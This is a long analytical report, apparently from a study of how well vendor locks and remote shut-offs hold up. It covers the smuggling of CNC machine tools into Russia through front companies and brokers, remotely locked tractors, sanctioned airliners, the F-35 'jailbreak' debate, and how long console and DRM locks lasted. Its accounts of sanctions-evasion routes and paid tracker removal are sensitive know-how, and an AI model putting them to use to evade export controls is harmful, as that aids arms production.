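The most likely explanation is that these lathes have no detector. When StateWatch's journalists posed as managers of a Russian radar company, a Chinese distributor first told them it was not allowed to supply Tsugami machines to Russia, then offered them any machine from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary without asking for information about the buyer. METI made detectors a condition of certain stock sales from Japan, but a lathe built in China is not exported from Japan. Cost would also have discouraged Tsugami from fitting detectors voluntarily. Japanese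 builders had complained to CISTEC about the cost of a detector on a small lathe, and about half of the world's 200,000 Tsugami lathes are in China, so even a cheap device would have been expensive in total.

No official has confirmed that the lathes lacked a detector, and the sales figures would look the same if someone had found a quick way to defeat one and used it on every lathe. But that would require a second secret operation, for which there is no evidence, while a missing detector requires only that Tsugami left it out to save money.

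European brands have the same gap. UNITED24 Media reports that between January 2023 and July 2024 Russia acquired at least 57 machines, worth more than $26.5 million, from European manufacturers' subsidiaries in countries such as Türkiye, China and India. Siemens and Fanuc also sell controllers to thousands of Chinese machine builders. StateWatch found in 2026 that the finished machines count as Chinese products and that Russian distributors import them legally. The Chinese builder would decide whether to fit a lock on such a machine, and has little reason to fit one against Russian customers.

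### Activation keys and false buyers

A builder can also deliver a machine locked and issue an activation key for its first start once the customer gets in touch. Unlike the code for a relocation detector, this key is needed even if the machine is never moved after delivery.

Kamil Galeev founded Rhodus, a group that studies Russian weapons production. In *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, he said that builders often withhold these keys and that a huge number of them have real-time access to their machines. He concluded that a builder nearly always knows it is supplying Russia, even if it can deny knowing which plant. IStories found that Russia imported at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth (roughly $70 million) of CNC machines and components in 2023.

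This total is far too low, as Galeev suspected. IStories began with a Rhodus list of brands seen in missile plants, which did not include Tsugami. Tsugami's $50 million would have been worth more than 4 billion roubles at the time, well over twice the 1.6 billion for the South Korean builder Doosan, which came top. Galeev added that goods arriving through Kyrgyzstan or Kazakhstan leave few records, and that importers often declare machine parts as something else.

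In June 2024 the same outlet explained how Russian plants get their keys. One of its journalists posed as a customer and asked a Russian dealer to supply a Western machine. The dealer's employee described arranging a fictitious sale to a company in a neighbouring country and sending the paperwork to the builder. If the builder believed it, the front company received the machine and its keys, and the dealer then activated the machine at the Russian plant. The plant was never to contact the builder directly. Requests for help went through the front company so that the builder wouldn't discover the sale was fictitious.

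Under this arrangement, the builder supplies the activation key, so nobody has to break it. The failure was in the builder's check of the buyer's papers.

The dealer did, however, turn down orders for machines that report their location, which it identified from the builder's specification. The employee explained that the builder would see that the machine was going to Russia, and the dealer would then be unable to activate it. This is the best public evidence that a location check stops anyone, because the employee was talking to a supposed customer and had a commercial reason to promise more. He also said that his company had imported equipment worth 4.5 billion roubles in 2023, so it was not a small dealer short of money or contacts. But the dealer had easier orders to fill and a front company to protect, so its refusals don't prove that it had tried to remove a tracker and failed.

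Software for designing parts and planning their production was even easier to keep using. A Russian supplier of Siemens software told the journalist that it still had permanent licences to sell, and that the programs ran without any connection to Siemens and would last another 10 to 15 years without updates. A second company offered a pirated copy of a system made by a French rival of Siemens, and described the sale on paper as a service. It began doing this after sanctions stopped the delivery of keys for orders that customers had already paid for, and it had more than ten clients. The company did get round a withheld key, but it obtained a working copy through a partner in the Netherlands, and the lock was on office software.

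The German builder Trumpf, whose components had reached the dealer through Estonia, was the only manufacturer to answer the outlet's questions for the June article. It said it complied with sanctions but could not control what its buyers resold. It had sold nothing directly to the Estonian company since 2018. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked 15 companies about a report on Western machines in Russia, and five answered: Sodick, Fanuc, DMG Mori, Spinner and Siemens.

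### DMG Mori's own staff

DMG Mori, which had a factory in Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, announced in March 2022 that it was leaving Russia, but Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* (2023) found that its two Russian subsidiaries still had 92 employees at the end of that year. A source close to the Russian management told Agentstvo that the factory had begun assembling at least 200 machines from parts in stock. In June 2022 a company linked to the subsidiaries' manager signed a contract worth 962 million roubles to supply equipment and put it into operation for a customer that served plants belonging to the state arms group Rostec. The same company repaired machines already in arms plants.

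In its reply, DMG Mori (2024) denied any part in illegal exports to Russia. According to the company, an internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that a few remaining employees in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-built machines without the knowledge of the responsible managers. The company said it had identified three buyers, all civilian. Agentstvo's source claimed that the parent company's management knew about the continuing sales and service. The documents do not establish what managers in Germany and Japan knew. Agentstvo later found papers for 42 machines from Ulyanovsk that went to that same supplier of Rostec plants between 2022 and 2024.

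In both accounts, the people who sold and commissioned these machines worked for the maker or had close ties to it. If the machines needed an unlock code, these people were well placed to get one without bypassing the lock.

DMG Mori had mothballed its Russian factory to keep its technology from the Russian government, but Russia took control of the plant by decree in February 2024. According to StateWatch, the factory had hired 40 workers by that summer, most of the former staff had returned, and it had produced its first CNC machine by September. Seven months is a quick restart, though the workers knew the product and may have had parts left over. In 2025 the factory reportedly exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models.

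DMG Mori also wrote in 2024 that it was fitting more devices to prevent unauthorised use after a machine is moved. In 2023 it had told the Financial Times that it was developing a way to track machines and remotely disable any used to make weapons. Many of its older machines presumably have neither safeguard. In 2026 the company repeated its denial to Morozova and colleagues, and again said it could not rule out that third parties had acquired machines and exported them illegally.

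### Second-hand machines

A relocation detector is meant to catch a used machine that leaves one workshop and starts up in another. If detectors were common and owners were defeating them, evidence of this should appear in the second-hand trade.

*War Machine* (2024), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates conflict and illicit trade, describes how such trade supplies Russia with machine tools. Its analyst searched Russian procurement records for companies that had imported foreign machine tools after February 2022, to see which ones sold to arms plants. The analyst also looked for machines in news reports, propaganda films and social media, then used trade data and leaked tax records to work out how they had reached Russia.

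Brokers in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were well placed to buy used machines from resellers abroad and send them on. In one of the five case studies, two South Korean resellers of used machines supplied a Hong Kong company, which shipped to a distributor in Moscow. Some brokers also supplied the Russian subsidiaries of foreign builders that had supposedly left the country. But C4ADS had little information on how the machines reached the brokers, and it excluded smuggling because smugglers falsify customs forms. Its records cover purchases and shipments, so they would not show work on a lock, which would have been done in a workshop before or after the journey.

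Morozova and colleagues tested the Turkish route. Posing as a fictitious Russian army supplier, they asked a broker for a lathe from DMG Mori's Polish factory. The broker offered a barely used one from a Turkish company, because importing a new machine had become riskier now that the buyer had to name its final user. Customs data showed at least 48 deliveries of that factory's machines from Türkiye to Russia since the invasion, including a used lathe for more than $80,000 in November 2024. IStories traced a similar case to a Spanish dealer, who had sold a used Swiss machine to a Turkish buyer and received confirmation that it had reached Türkiye. Customs records show a Swiss machine of the same make, sent by a Spanish dealer, in Russia in March 2023.

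It is not known whether any of these machines had a detector. The brokers sold them as usable, so either the machines had no detector, or somebody got a code or removed the lock. A builder could often find out by checking a machine's serial number against its records of the detectors it fitted and the codes it issued. No builder has published such a comparison.

### A Chinese laboratory and a tulip trader

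Nikkei's *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program* reports a roughly year-long investigation in which the Japanese newspaper and outside experts analysed more than 900 bidding and contract documents that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had disclosed since 2022. They found dozens of Western company and product names. Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG Mori, OPS-Ingersoll and Heidenhain among the German makers whose products may have reached the laboratory.

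Nikkei judged that the sales appeared to be legal for the Western companies, since the laboratory bought through tenders. That makes it less likely that anyone had to defeat a lock by technical means. A Chinese bidder could order a machine, have it delivered and get any required code entered in the usual way, while the builder believed the customer was harmless. The reporters also named a technician from the laboratory whom Chinese state media had shown operating an advanced Japanese machine. This is the strongest proof a field trace can give that a machine runs, but it doesn't show whether the machine had a detector or, if it did, who entered the code.

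Written conditions failed more clearly in a North Korean case. A European company had supplied control units and software licences for six-axis machines to Shenyang Machine Tools, China's largest machine-tool builder, on condition that they not be passed on to North Korea or other sanctioned states. *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company's Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) reports that a European government found evidence of at least two such machines reaching North Korea in 2015. China's inquiry found three and concluded that the final customer was a small tulip trader in a Chinese border city who had paid in cash.

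The controls in these machines were valuable enough to need export approval, and the licences were genuine. Apparently nothing in them depended on which country the machine was in. A location check might not have helped anyway, because the seller had built the machines and some of its officials knew where they were going.

### Offers to remove trackers

The closest thing to evidence that anyone has defeated the trackers is a company's offer to disable them. The dealer who refused orders for tracked machines told the undercover journalist that its richest clients had found specialists who could disable the trackers. People discussed this widely in machinery chat groups. The journalist then found a company that modernised machines and promised to disable a GPS tracker for 500,000 to one million roubles (about $5,600 to $11,200).

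If the offer was genuine, the fee would be 7 to 14% of the price of that $80,000 lathe. Paying the higher fee for all 280 machines that may have arrived since the invasion would cost about $3 million, a small sum for a government at war. Like the price of a delete tune, though, the fee is evidence only of the cost of repeating a bypass.

But the journalist did not buy the service, and the company's customers could hardly complain to the police if it failed. Some trackers only report a machine's position, and disabling one does not start a machine that needs a key to unlock it. The offer makes it likely that Russian technicians can deal with at least some location devices, but it does not show that they have restarted a machine after a detector locked it.

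No investigation has documented a plant replacing a controller either, although plants would have little trouble finding a replacement because many Siemens and Fanuc controls enter Russia inside Chinese machines.

| Machines | Likeliest explanation | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of the 1,400 in Russian arms plants | Not moved after installation | Well supported by dated videos and contracts |
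| Tsugami lathes bought new through China | No lock fitted | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Chinese-built machines with Western controllers | No lock against Russian use | Plausible |
| Machines bought through front companies | Builder issued the key after being deceived | A dealer's own description |
| DMG Mori machines from Ulyanovsk | Staff or linked dealers could supply any code | The maker admits 122 sales by its staff |
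| Six-axis machines sent to North Korea | No location check, or the builder supplied the code | Inferred from the sale |
| Machines at the Chinese laboratory | Code supplied in the ordinary way, or none needed | Weak |
| Used machines sent through Türkiye and Hong Kong | Unknown | Builders' records could settle it |
| Machines with trackers disabled for a fee | Tracker, and perhaps lock, defeated | An offer and second-hand reports |

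None of these machines refutes the Japanese associations' claim that a machine is harmless once its detector has been triggered. A counterexample could easily exist without anyone outside Russia or China hearing of it, since the plant would have no reason to publicise it.

Smugglers have also had little need to break locks. They could buy a machine without a detector, or get a key by lying to a builder that sold thousands of machines a year and could not visit every customer. A state whose lithography tools had just been shut off would have to attack the locks themselves, because neither option would be available. No other company makes EUV tools, and a company that had disabled a few dozen very expensive machines would know where each one was and who was asking for the code.

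## Machines shut off by their makers in war and under sanctions

In 2022 Russian troops stole farm machines from a Deere dealer in Ukraine, and somebody then disabled them remotely. The theft differed from the smuggling of machine tools into Russian arms plants, in which front companies deceive the seller. The case is one of the closest parallels to a toolmaker shutting off a hostile state's lithography tools. More often, makers have stopped providing parts, updates and repairs without disabling the machine itself.

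### The tractors from Melitopol

Russian troops occupying Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from the dealer Agrotek. Fylyppov and Lister reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (CNN, 1 May 2022) that the troops shipped equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that it was locked and they could not use any of it. Satellite tracking last located it in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

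It is less clear who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer. The Drive pointed out that the reports did not identify the sender, and that Deere itself can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. The answer would matter to the thieves, troops who had just looted a dealership, because if a dealer can lock and unlock a machine, the means of unlocking it may be on many dealers' computers.

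CNN's account depends on one unnamed local businessman. The German broadcaster DW also drew on the dealer's Facebook posts and on a comment from Väderstad, a Swedish maker of farm implements. Väderstad confirmed the remote locking but may have been repeating what the dealer had told it. The theft and the lock are therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that not one machine would run is weaker.

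According to the businessman, the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. The consultants might have started with cracked copies of Deere's dealer program, which had circulated since at least 2017, though it is not known whether that program can lift a remote lock. Cutting the machines' connection would presumably not have helped once they had received and stored the lock command.

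CNN published its report less than ten weeks after the invasion began, so the lock is known to have held for ten weeks at most. There seems to be no later account of the machines, so the lock may or may not have been bypassed since. A farmer in Chechnya with a working stolen combine worth about $300,000 would not advertise it, and Ukrainians had good reason to prefer the story that the stolen machines never started. The thieves may also have given up on the lock and sold the machines for parts.

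### Gas compressors

Stories that foreign makers have shut down gas compressors in Russia by remote command are harder to believe, because there seems to be no public record of this happening. At least some compressors could be managed remotely. Advanced Television's *Eutelsat, Gazprom partner to reduce greenhouse gas* (2021) describes a satellite link that the state gas company Gazprom used to manage mobile compressor stations across a large part of Russia. But that link connected Gazprom to its own equipment, so a maker could have used it only if Gazprom had given the maker access or someone had broken in.

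On a Friday in early September 2022, Gazprom said it had found an oil leak in the last working turbine at Portovaya, the compressor station that fed the Nord Stream 1 pipeline from Russia to Germany, and would supply no gas until the leak was repaired. Siemens Energy, which had serviced the pipeline's turbines, replied the next day that such a leak would not usually affect a turbine's operation, that technicians could seal it on site and that the station had other turbines available. It also said that nobody had hired it to do the work. On Monday Gazprom quoted Siemens Energy as saying that only a specialised repair company could remove the cause of the leak, and declared the station a hazardous facility that could not legally operate, as the Cyprus Mail (2022) reported.

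Neither company in this exchange suggested that anyone had sent a shutdown command. The Kremlin blamed Western sanctions. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, had already concluded that a dispute over returning a Siemens turbine to Gazprom was a pretext for cutting Germany's gas. If OSW was right, the holder of the machines had a motive to claim that working machines could not run. A state whose lithography tools had been shut off might also have a motive to hide that it had got them running again, since its rivals would relax if they thought the plants were idle.

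Gazprom has also been replacing foreign turbines. Rostec, the Russian state arms and engineering group, announced that one of its factories had shipped Gazprom four gas turbine packages to replace foreign equipment. Two went to the Bovanenkovo gas field, where Gazprom planned to replace the engines of five compressor units, and three more were due in 2023. Rostec was advertising its own products, but replacing the engines is plausible because Russia already built ones of the right size. A compressor station that shuts down and later restarts may therefore have a new engine, without anyone having bypassed any lock on the old one.

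### Boeing and Airbus aircraft in Russia

Russian airlines have kept foreign machines running without their makers' support on a far larger scale. After sanctions took effect in March 2022, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them with parts, manuals, software updates and technical support. Neither company is known to have sent any aircraft a command to stop. An airliner doesn't need its maker's permission to take off, so the airlines had no lock to bypass.

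Russian airlines grounded many aircraft in March 2022 but later returned them to service. By August, according to a count in Fortune (2022), Aeroflot, S7 and Pobeda had over 20% more aircraft in service than before the war. The article argued that stripping some aircraft to repair others could not alone explain the rise, and called for stricter enforcement of sanctions. Stripping aircraft does leave fewer to fly, but airlines also have spare parts in stock and usually fly more in August than in February, so the rise does not prove that smuggled parts were already arriving in quantity.

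Maintenance schedules help explain why the cut-off had so little effect at first. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that aircraft need more intensive service after roughly 200 flights, and that mechanics take them apart for a thorough examination every decade or so. Russian airlines have more than 700 foreign aircraft. If these examinations are evenly spread, about 70 fall due each year, so a cut-off affects perhaps 20 aircraft over one summer and about 280 over four years.

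The airlines used the time to find other suppliers. BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025* cites research on customs data that found about €1 billion worth of Airbus and Boeing parts entered Russia between February 2022 and September 2024. The parts came from over 360 companies in about 4,000 shipments, or 125 a month. About two-thirds of the parts were new. The shipments included complete engines, landing gear and flight management computers.

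There seems to be no public account of Russian engineers breaking a software lock on a Western airliner. The fleet's survival is not evidence that they did, because an airline that can buy a working flight computer does not need to defeat the old one's software protection. The airlines could buy parts from many companies because the same aircraft models fly all over the world, whereas lithography tools are rare.

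In June 2025 Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that Russian companies had maintained Airbus and Boeing aircraft without the verification that the makers require, and that he wanted the makers to recognise this work afterwards (The Moscow Times, 2025). He had little to gain by admitting to unapproved repairs, so he is more believable on this point than most sources. He also said that the United States had frozen about $500 million worth of aircraft parts that Russia had bought, which suggests that enforcement stopped a substantial amount.

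Russian airlines also kept stripping aircraft for parts. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025) describes a contract under which the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr would give Aeroflot eight Boeings (six 737s and two 747s) solely for dismantling. It also cites a forecast by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that the Russian civilian fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026.

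Russia does not seem to have lost half its airliners. JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*, published four years after the sanctions began, says that Russian airlines were still flying, many with nearly as many passengers as before the war. JBizNews is a minor outlet, but the loss of half a country's airliners would be hard to hide. Ukraine's intelligence service wants sanctions to look effective and Russian airlines want passengers to feel safe, so general claims from either side deserve some skepticism.

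More specific reports suggest a slower decline. Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) cites the newspaper Izvestia as reporting that passenger traffic fell in 2025 because the fleet had shrunk. It also says that airlines were bringing old aircraft back into service. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service says that fewer than 60 of the 93 foreign wide-body aircraft left in Russia are airworthy. Wide-bodies might well suffer first, because a small fleet has fewer aircraft to strip for parts.

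Safety is harder to measure. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said his company could not monitor or support the aircraft as it normally would and was worried about how airlines were maintaining them, according to Air Freight News' *Russian air travel is back, but aircraft lack service, parts*. Aviaincident, a channel that monitors Russian aviation, recorded more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings in the first eleven months of 2025, about four times as many as in the same period of 2024. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, but a fourfold increase in one year is large, and it came in the fourth year of the cut-off, long after the airlines had shown they could keep flying.

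Aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia expected software to be a particular problem for Russia's modern aircraft. In DW's *Sanctions*, he says they need regular updates far more than Iran's fleet, much of which dates from the 1970s and 1980s. "You can fake it a lot more easily with older-generation jets," he says. The Russian fleet has nevertheless flown for more than four years without the makers' support. Aboulafia may still be right that missing updates do harm, since outdated software can make an aircraft less safe or less useful without stopping it from flying.

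### Satellite terminals

Cut-offs take effect faster when the maker also runs a service the machine needs. Russian troops in Ukraine used terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, until a shutdown. Euromaidan Press' *“It’s ass”: Ukraine’s intelligence intercepts Russian troops struggling with Gazprom terminals* reports that they then turned to a system run by Gazprom's space subsidiary. It had only five satellites, used mostly for civilian customers, and front-line units had neither stable video nor reliable links to their drones.

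Ukrainian intelligence chose which intercepted conversations to release and was unlikely to include satisfied users. But the shortage of satellites is a physical limit that better ground equipment would not remove. The troops still had the Starlink terminals, and a skilled engineer could perhaps have altered their software, but SpaceX's satellites would still not have connected to them.

A supplier can also restrict a machine without stopping it. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their terminals for Starshield, a military version of Starlink, no longer worked above roughly 160 km/h, which disrupted their fast drones. Marinero writes in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, a personal newsletter, that accounts differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, had ordered the limit. Musk said that the American government controlled Starshield, and later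 that Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Outsiders could not be sure who had imposed the limit, even though it was easy to observe and America had been helping Ukraine.

### Whether a government could jailbreak the F-35

The Netherlands depends on the United States in a similar way for its F-35 fighters. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, was asked on a Dutch podcast how a country might still upgrade the aircraft if American updates stopped. He said "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a device means removing its maker's software restrictions. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, notes that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively.

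Nothing had been shut off, and nobody had shown a jailbreak. Trevithick describes older rumours of a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable exported F-35s remotely as completely unsubstantiated. In March 2025, Tuinman had told parliament that his ministry knew of no such switch and that the office running the F-35 programme had denied there was one. In the same answer, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025), he said that the ministry did not have the source code for all its American weapons and in many cases lacked the technical knowledge to maintain such software itself. This is hard to reconcile with what he said on the podcast eleven months later.

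The fullest technical reply came from David Cenciotti, an aviation journalist with a degree in computer engineering. In The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026), he argues that the F-35 almost certainly accepts only signed software and keeps its keys in protected hardware. Installing an altered version of the software, which has more than eight million lines of code, would probably require the signing keys, Lockheed Martin's systems for building and testing it, and the network that distributes it.

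Cenciotti acknowledges that the details are classified and that he is reasoning from common practice. Signing would not rule out the usual workarounds, such as exploiting a bug in the software already on board. He accepts that the F-35 can probably be hacked but doubts this would achieve much, because somebody would have to maintain and test the altered software for as long as the aircraft flew.

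In TechSpot's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners says any flaws in the F-35 are very unlikely to become public because researchers can't buy one as they can an iPhone. An air force that found a flaw would also keep quiet about it.

Trevithick mainly objects that a jailbreak would not supply spare parts. The aircraft depend on supply chains subject to American export controls, and he expects that without those supply chains they "would be quickly grounded". Cenciotti instead predicts a gradual loss of capability as the aircraft fall behind on updates and on the files that describe enemy defences. Much of the disagreement depends on how many spare parts a country holds. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 how long Dutch stocks would last without American supplies, Tuinman did not say. Russian airlines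 kept flying longer than many people expected, but they could buy parts around the world, and F-35 parts are much harder to buy discreetly.

The Dutch government has not said whether it is possible to jailbreak an F-35, even when a member of parliament asked Tuinman's successor, Derk Boswijk, directly in writing. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD)* (Boswijk, 2026), he replied only that Tuinman's remark concerned a very unlikely situation, that Tuinman had not advocated breaking the F-35 agreements and that the Netherlands still supported the programme. In *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders (beiden PVV)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), he declined to speculate about what the country would lose if the Americans withheld parts in response. The government would have reason to keep quiet either way, since it would not want Washington to learn that it could jailbreak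 the aircraft or anyone else to learn that it could not.

Israel negotiated more independence for itself. According to Trevithick, it is the only country known to have secured the right to install its own software on its F-35s. It can also operate them outside the American support network and do the heaviest maintenance itself. Buyers of lithography tools could ask for similar rights, but they would have to get them before a crisis, and a toolmaker expected to enforce a limit on AI chips would have good reason to refuse.

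## How long locks have held, and what the record leaves out

Averaging the times people took to break earlier vendor locks underestimates how long a new one will last, because nearly all the recorded times come from locks that somebody broke. Most of the industrial cases are also poorly dated. Game consoles, graphics cards and video games are less similar to factory machines, but their release dates are known, and the locks on a few of them held for years while skilled people tried to break them.

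### The industrial cases on one scale

| Lock | Type | Attackers | Time to first break | Person-months | Grade of success | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newag trains | Local check, unprotected settings | Three hired hackers | 2 months | Up to 6 | A fleet ran | Known to within weeks |
| Deere displays | Local check, unsigned firmware | One researcher with some help | 12 months at most | 2 to 12 | One display, no tractor | Estimated |
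| Building controllers | Local check, one shared key | A security company's team | Unpublished | Unknown | A whole building ran | Known to the month |
| Deere's dealer program | Withheld function, later copied | Crackers in Eastern Europe | Unpublished | Unknown | Many machines | Unknown |
| Diesel engine controllers | Local check | Tuning companies | Unpublished | Unknown | About half a million trucks | Unknown |
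| Zoomlion pump trucks | Remote shut-off by command | A paid unlocker | Unpublished | Unknown | A handful of trucks | Unknown |
| Deere machines stolen in Ukraine | Remote shut-off | Consultants in Russia | Unbroken after 10 weeks at most | Unknown | None known | Known to within weeks |
| Exported machine tools | Relocation detector | Unknown | No confirmed break | Unknown | None confirmed | Unknown |

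Only the first two rows give a time to the first break, and the Deere figure is an upper limit. Both locks were weak.

Even in a well-documented case, estimates of how long a lock held can vary widely depending on the starting point. Newag delivered the Lower Silesian trains in 2017 and the hackers restarted one in 2022, which is five years counted from delivery. But no outsider is known to have been working on the lock for most of that time. Counting from the start of the hackers' work gives two months, which is closer to the situation of a government whose machines have just stopped.

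### Game consoles

Console makers lock their machines so that they run only approved programs, and hobbyists attack the locks to run their own. In their talk *Console Hacking 2010* at a German hacker congress, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) showed a table of how long these attacks had taken. Nintendo's Wii lasted one month, Microsoft's original Xbox four months and the Xbox 360 twelve.

These times depend on what counts as a break. The table gives the original Xbox four months because hobbyists took that long to run the Linux operating system on it. According to the security company RET2 (2023), a researcher had already read out the console's secret start-up code within three months of launch. An earlier version of the table, in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, gives the first iPhone one month, and the 2010 version gives it 11 days.

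The entry for Sony's PlayStation 3 changed the most. The earlier table lists the console as "not yet" broken. The 2010 talk first gave four years, then replaced this with 12 months and the remark "hacked after it was closed", apparently counting from when Sony released a model that could not run Linux. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona mention the same theory, that hobbyists left the console alone for more than three years because Sony already let them run Linux on it.

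The theory suited bushing and colleagues, who wanted makers to keep their consoles open. It is plausible, but the first successful attack, in early 2010, used the Linux feature. Because the feature both removed a motive for attacking the lock and provided a way to do it, neither four years nor 12 months is a reliable measure of how hard the lock was to break.

The Xbox One's lock held longer than any other console's. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Markus Gaasedelen presented the first break of its start-up code in 2026, after roughly 12 years. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says that many earlier attempts had failed. The method works only on the original model and is too complex for most owners.

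Other researchers had published an exploit in 2024 that gave owners full control of the part of the console where apps run. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, quotes one of the exploit's developers as saying that it was not a jailbreak, since Microsoft's own developer mode opens the same area. A count based on headlines would have recorded the Xbox One's lock as lasting ten years instead of twelve, even though this exploit fell well short of unlocking the console.

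### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 the chipmaker Nvidia began selling graphics cards that ran at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to steer the cards towards gamers, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Miners who got round the limit would earn more from each card.

Nvidia defeated the first version of its mining limiter itself by accidentally publishing a driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) without the limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Outsiders took longer to break the revised version. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* dates an unlock to 70% of full mining speed to August 2021, about six months after the limiter's launch. The full unlock followed in May 2022, about fifteen months after launch, on all but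 two models.

The two remaining models carried a third version, introduced in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash, the same mining-software company, soon unlocked 90% of their mining speed. Experience with one version apparently shortened the work on the next. Repeating the bypass took almost no effort, because a miner only had to download a program.

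### Copy protection on games

Game publishers add copy protection that stops a game from running unless the player has bought it. In an early count, *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, Grimshaw (2010) found that pirates had cracked 63% of the games by release day and 92% within two days. These percentages are rough, because Grimshaw does not give the number of games and worked for a company that seems to have sold a rival product. The best-protected game in the article held for 422 days.

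Grimshaw noticed that the games that took longest to crack had mostly been among the first to use a new kind of protection. Later games with the same protection were cracked faster. A list of games therefore mixes a few first breaks with many repeats, and its median time to crack mostly reflects the repeats.

Denuvo, a later product, did better for a while. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) reports that games from 2018 took up to 64 days to crack, while those cracked in early 2019 took 13 days or less. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, later studied 86 Denuvo games released between 2014 and 2022. According to heise online's *Games*, he found that a crack cost a publisher revenue mainly in the first twelve weeks after release and made almost no difference later.

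A publisher therefore has little reason to pay for protection that lasts five years. Some of the locks in these data were short-lived because their buyers didn't need them to last. A toolmaker asked to secure a shut-off for years would want longer-lasting protection.

| Lock | Type | Attackers | Time to first break | Grade of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denuvo games, 2018–19 | Local check, sometimes with an online service | Piracy groups | 0 to 64 days, some unbroken | Every copy of a game |
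| Wii | Local check, encrypted start-up | Hobbyists | 1 month | Own programs ran |
| Original Xbox | Local check, signed programs | Hobbyists | 4 months | Linux ran |
| Xbox 360 | Local check, signed programs, encrypted memory | Hobbyists | 12 months | Linux ran |
| Nvidia's limiter | Local check, partly in the driver | Mining-software developers | 15 months | Most models at full speed |
| PlayStation 3 | Local check, signed programs, isolated processor | Hobbyists | 4 years, or 12 months | Own programs ran |
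| Xbox One | Local check, keys and start-up code in hardware | Security researchers | About 12 years | Original model only |

The start dates here are all accurate to within a month, except the PlayStation 3's, which is disputed. Nobody recorded the hours worked, so the effort in person-months is unknown in every case.

### Counting the locks that nobody has broken

If a lock is still unbroken after two years, its eventual lifetime is unknown but longer than two years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving it out makes locks look weaker than they are, and so does treating the lock as broken on the day it was last checked.

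The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of locks still unbroken over time. Each time locks are broken, it multiplies the share by (1 − *d*/*n*), where *d* is the number broken and *n* is the number that were unbroken and under observation just before. A censored lock counts in *n* until observation of it ends.

Pirates cracked four of the games on PC Gamer's list for early 2019 after 4, 6, 6 and 13 days. Three more were still uncracked in May 2019, when each had been on sale for more than 13 days. These counts exclude Rage 2 and Devil May Cry 5, because their publishers had also released a copy of the program without Denuvo, so pirates never had to break the lock.

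| Day | Unbroken beforehand | Cracked | Share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 86% × 4/6 = 57% |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 57% × 3/4 = 43% |

The locks on the four cracked games held for a median of 6 days. Including the uncracked games raises the median to 13 days. Adding the 2018 games that PC Gamer names doesn't change either median. The increase from 6 to 13 days comes entirely from two uncracked games that depend on online services, Mortal Kombat 11 and The Division 2.

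The same correction matters for consoles. Six consoles in the 2010 table have definite times of 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 12 months, a median of 5. Adding the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One, whose locks lasted longer than any of these, raises the median to 9. That is probably too high, because the Xbox One was included because its lock is famous for surviving, and other consoles launched since 2006, such as the PlayStation 4 and the Nintendo Switch, are missing.

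A lock's long survival is evidence of its strength only if people tried to break it. A lock with a one-in-four chance of being broken each year would last ten years only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a decade of failed attacks on the Xbox One is good evidence that its yearly risk was lower. Relocation detectors have gone much longer without a confirmed break, since builders have fitted them from 2001. But nobody knows how many people have seriously attacked one, or whether any succeeded in secret. Secret breaks would make locks look stronger than they are, the opposite of the error from ignoring unbroken locks.

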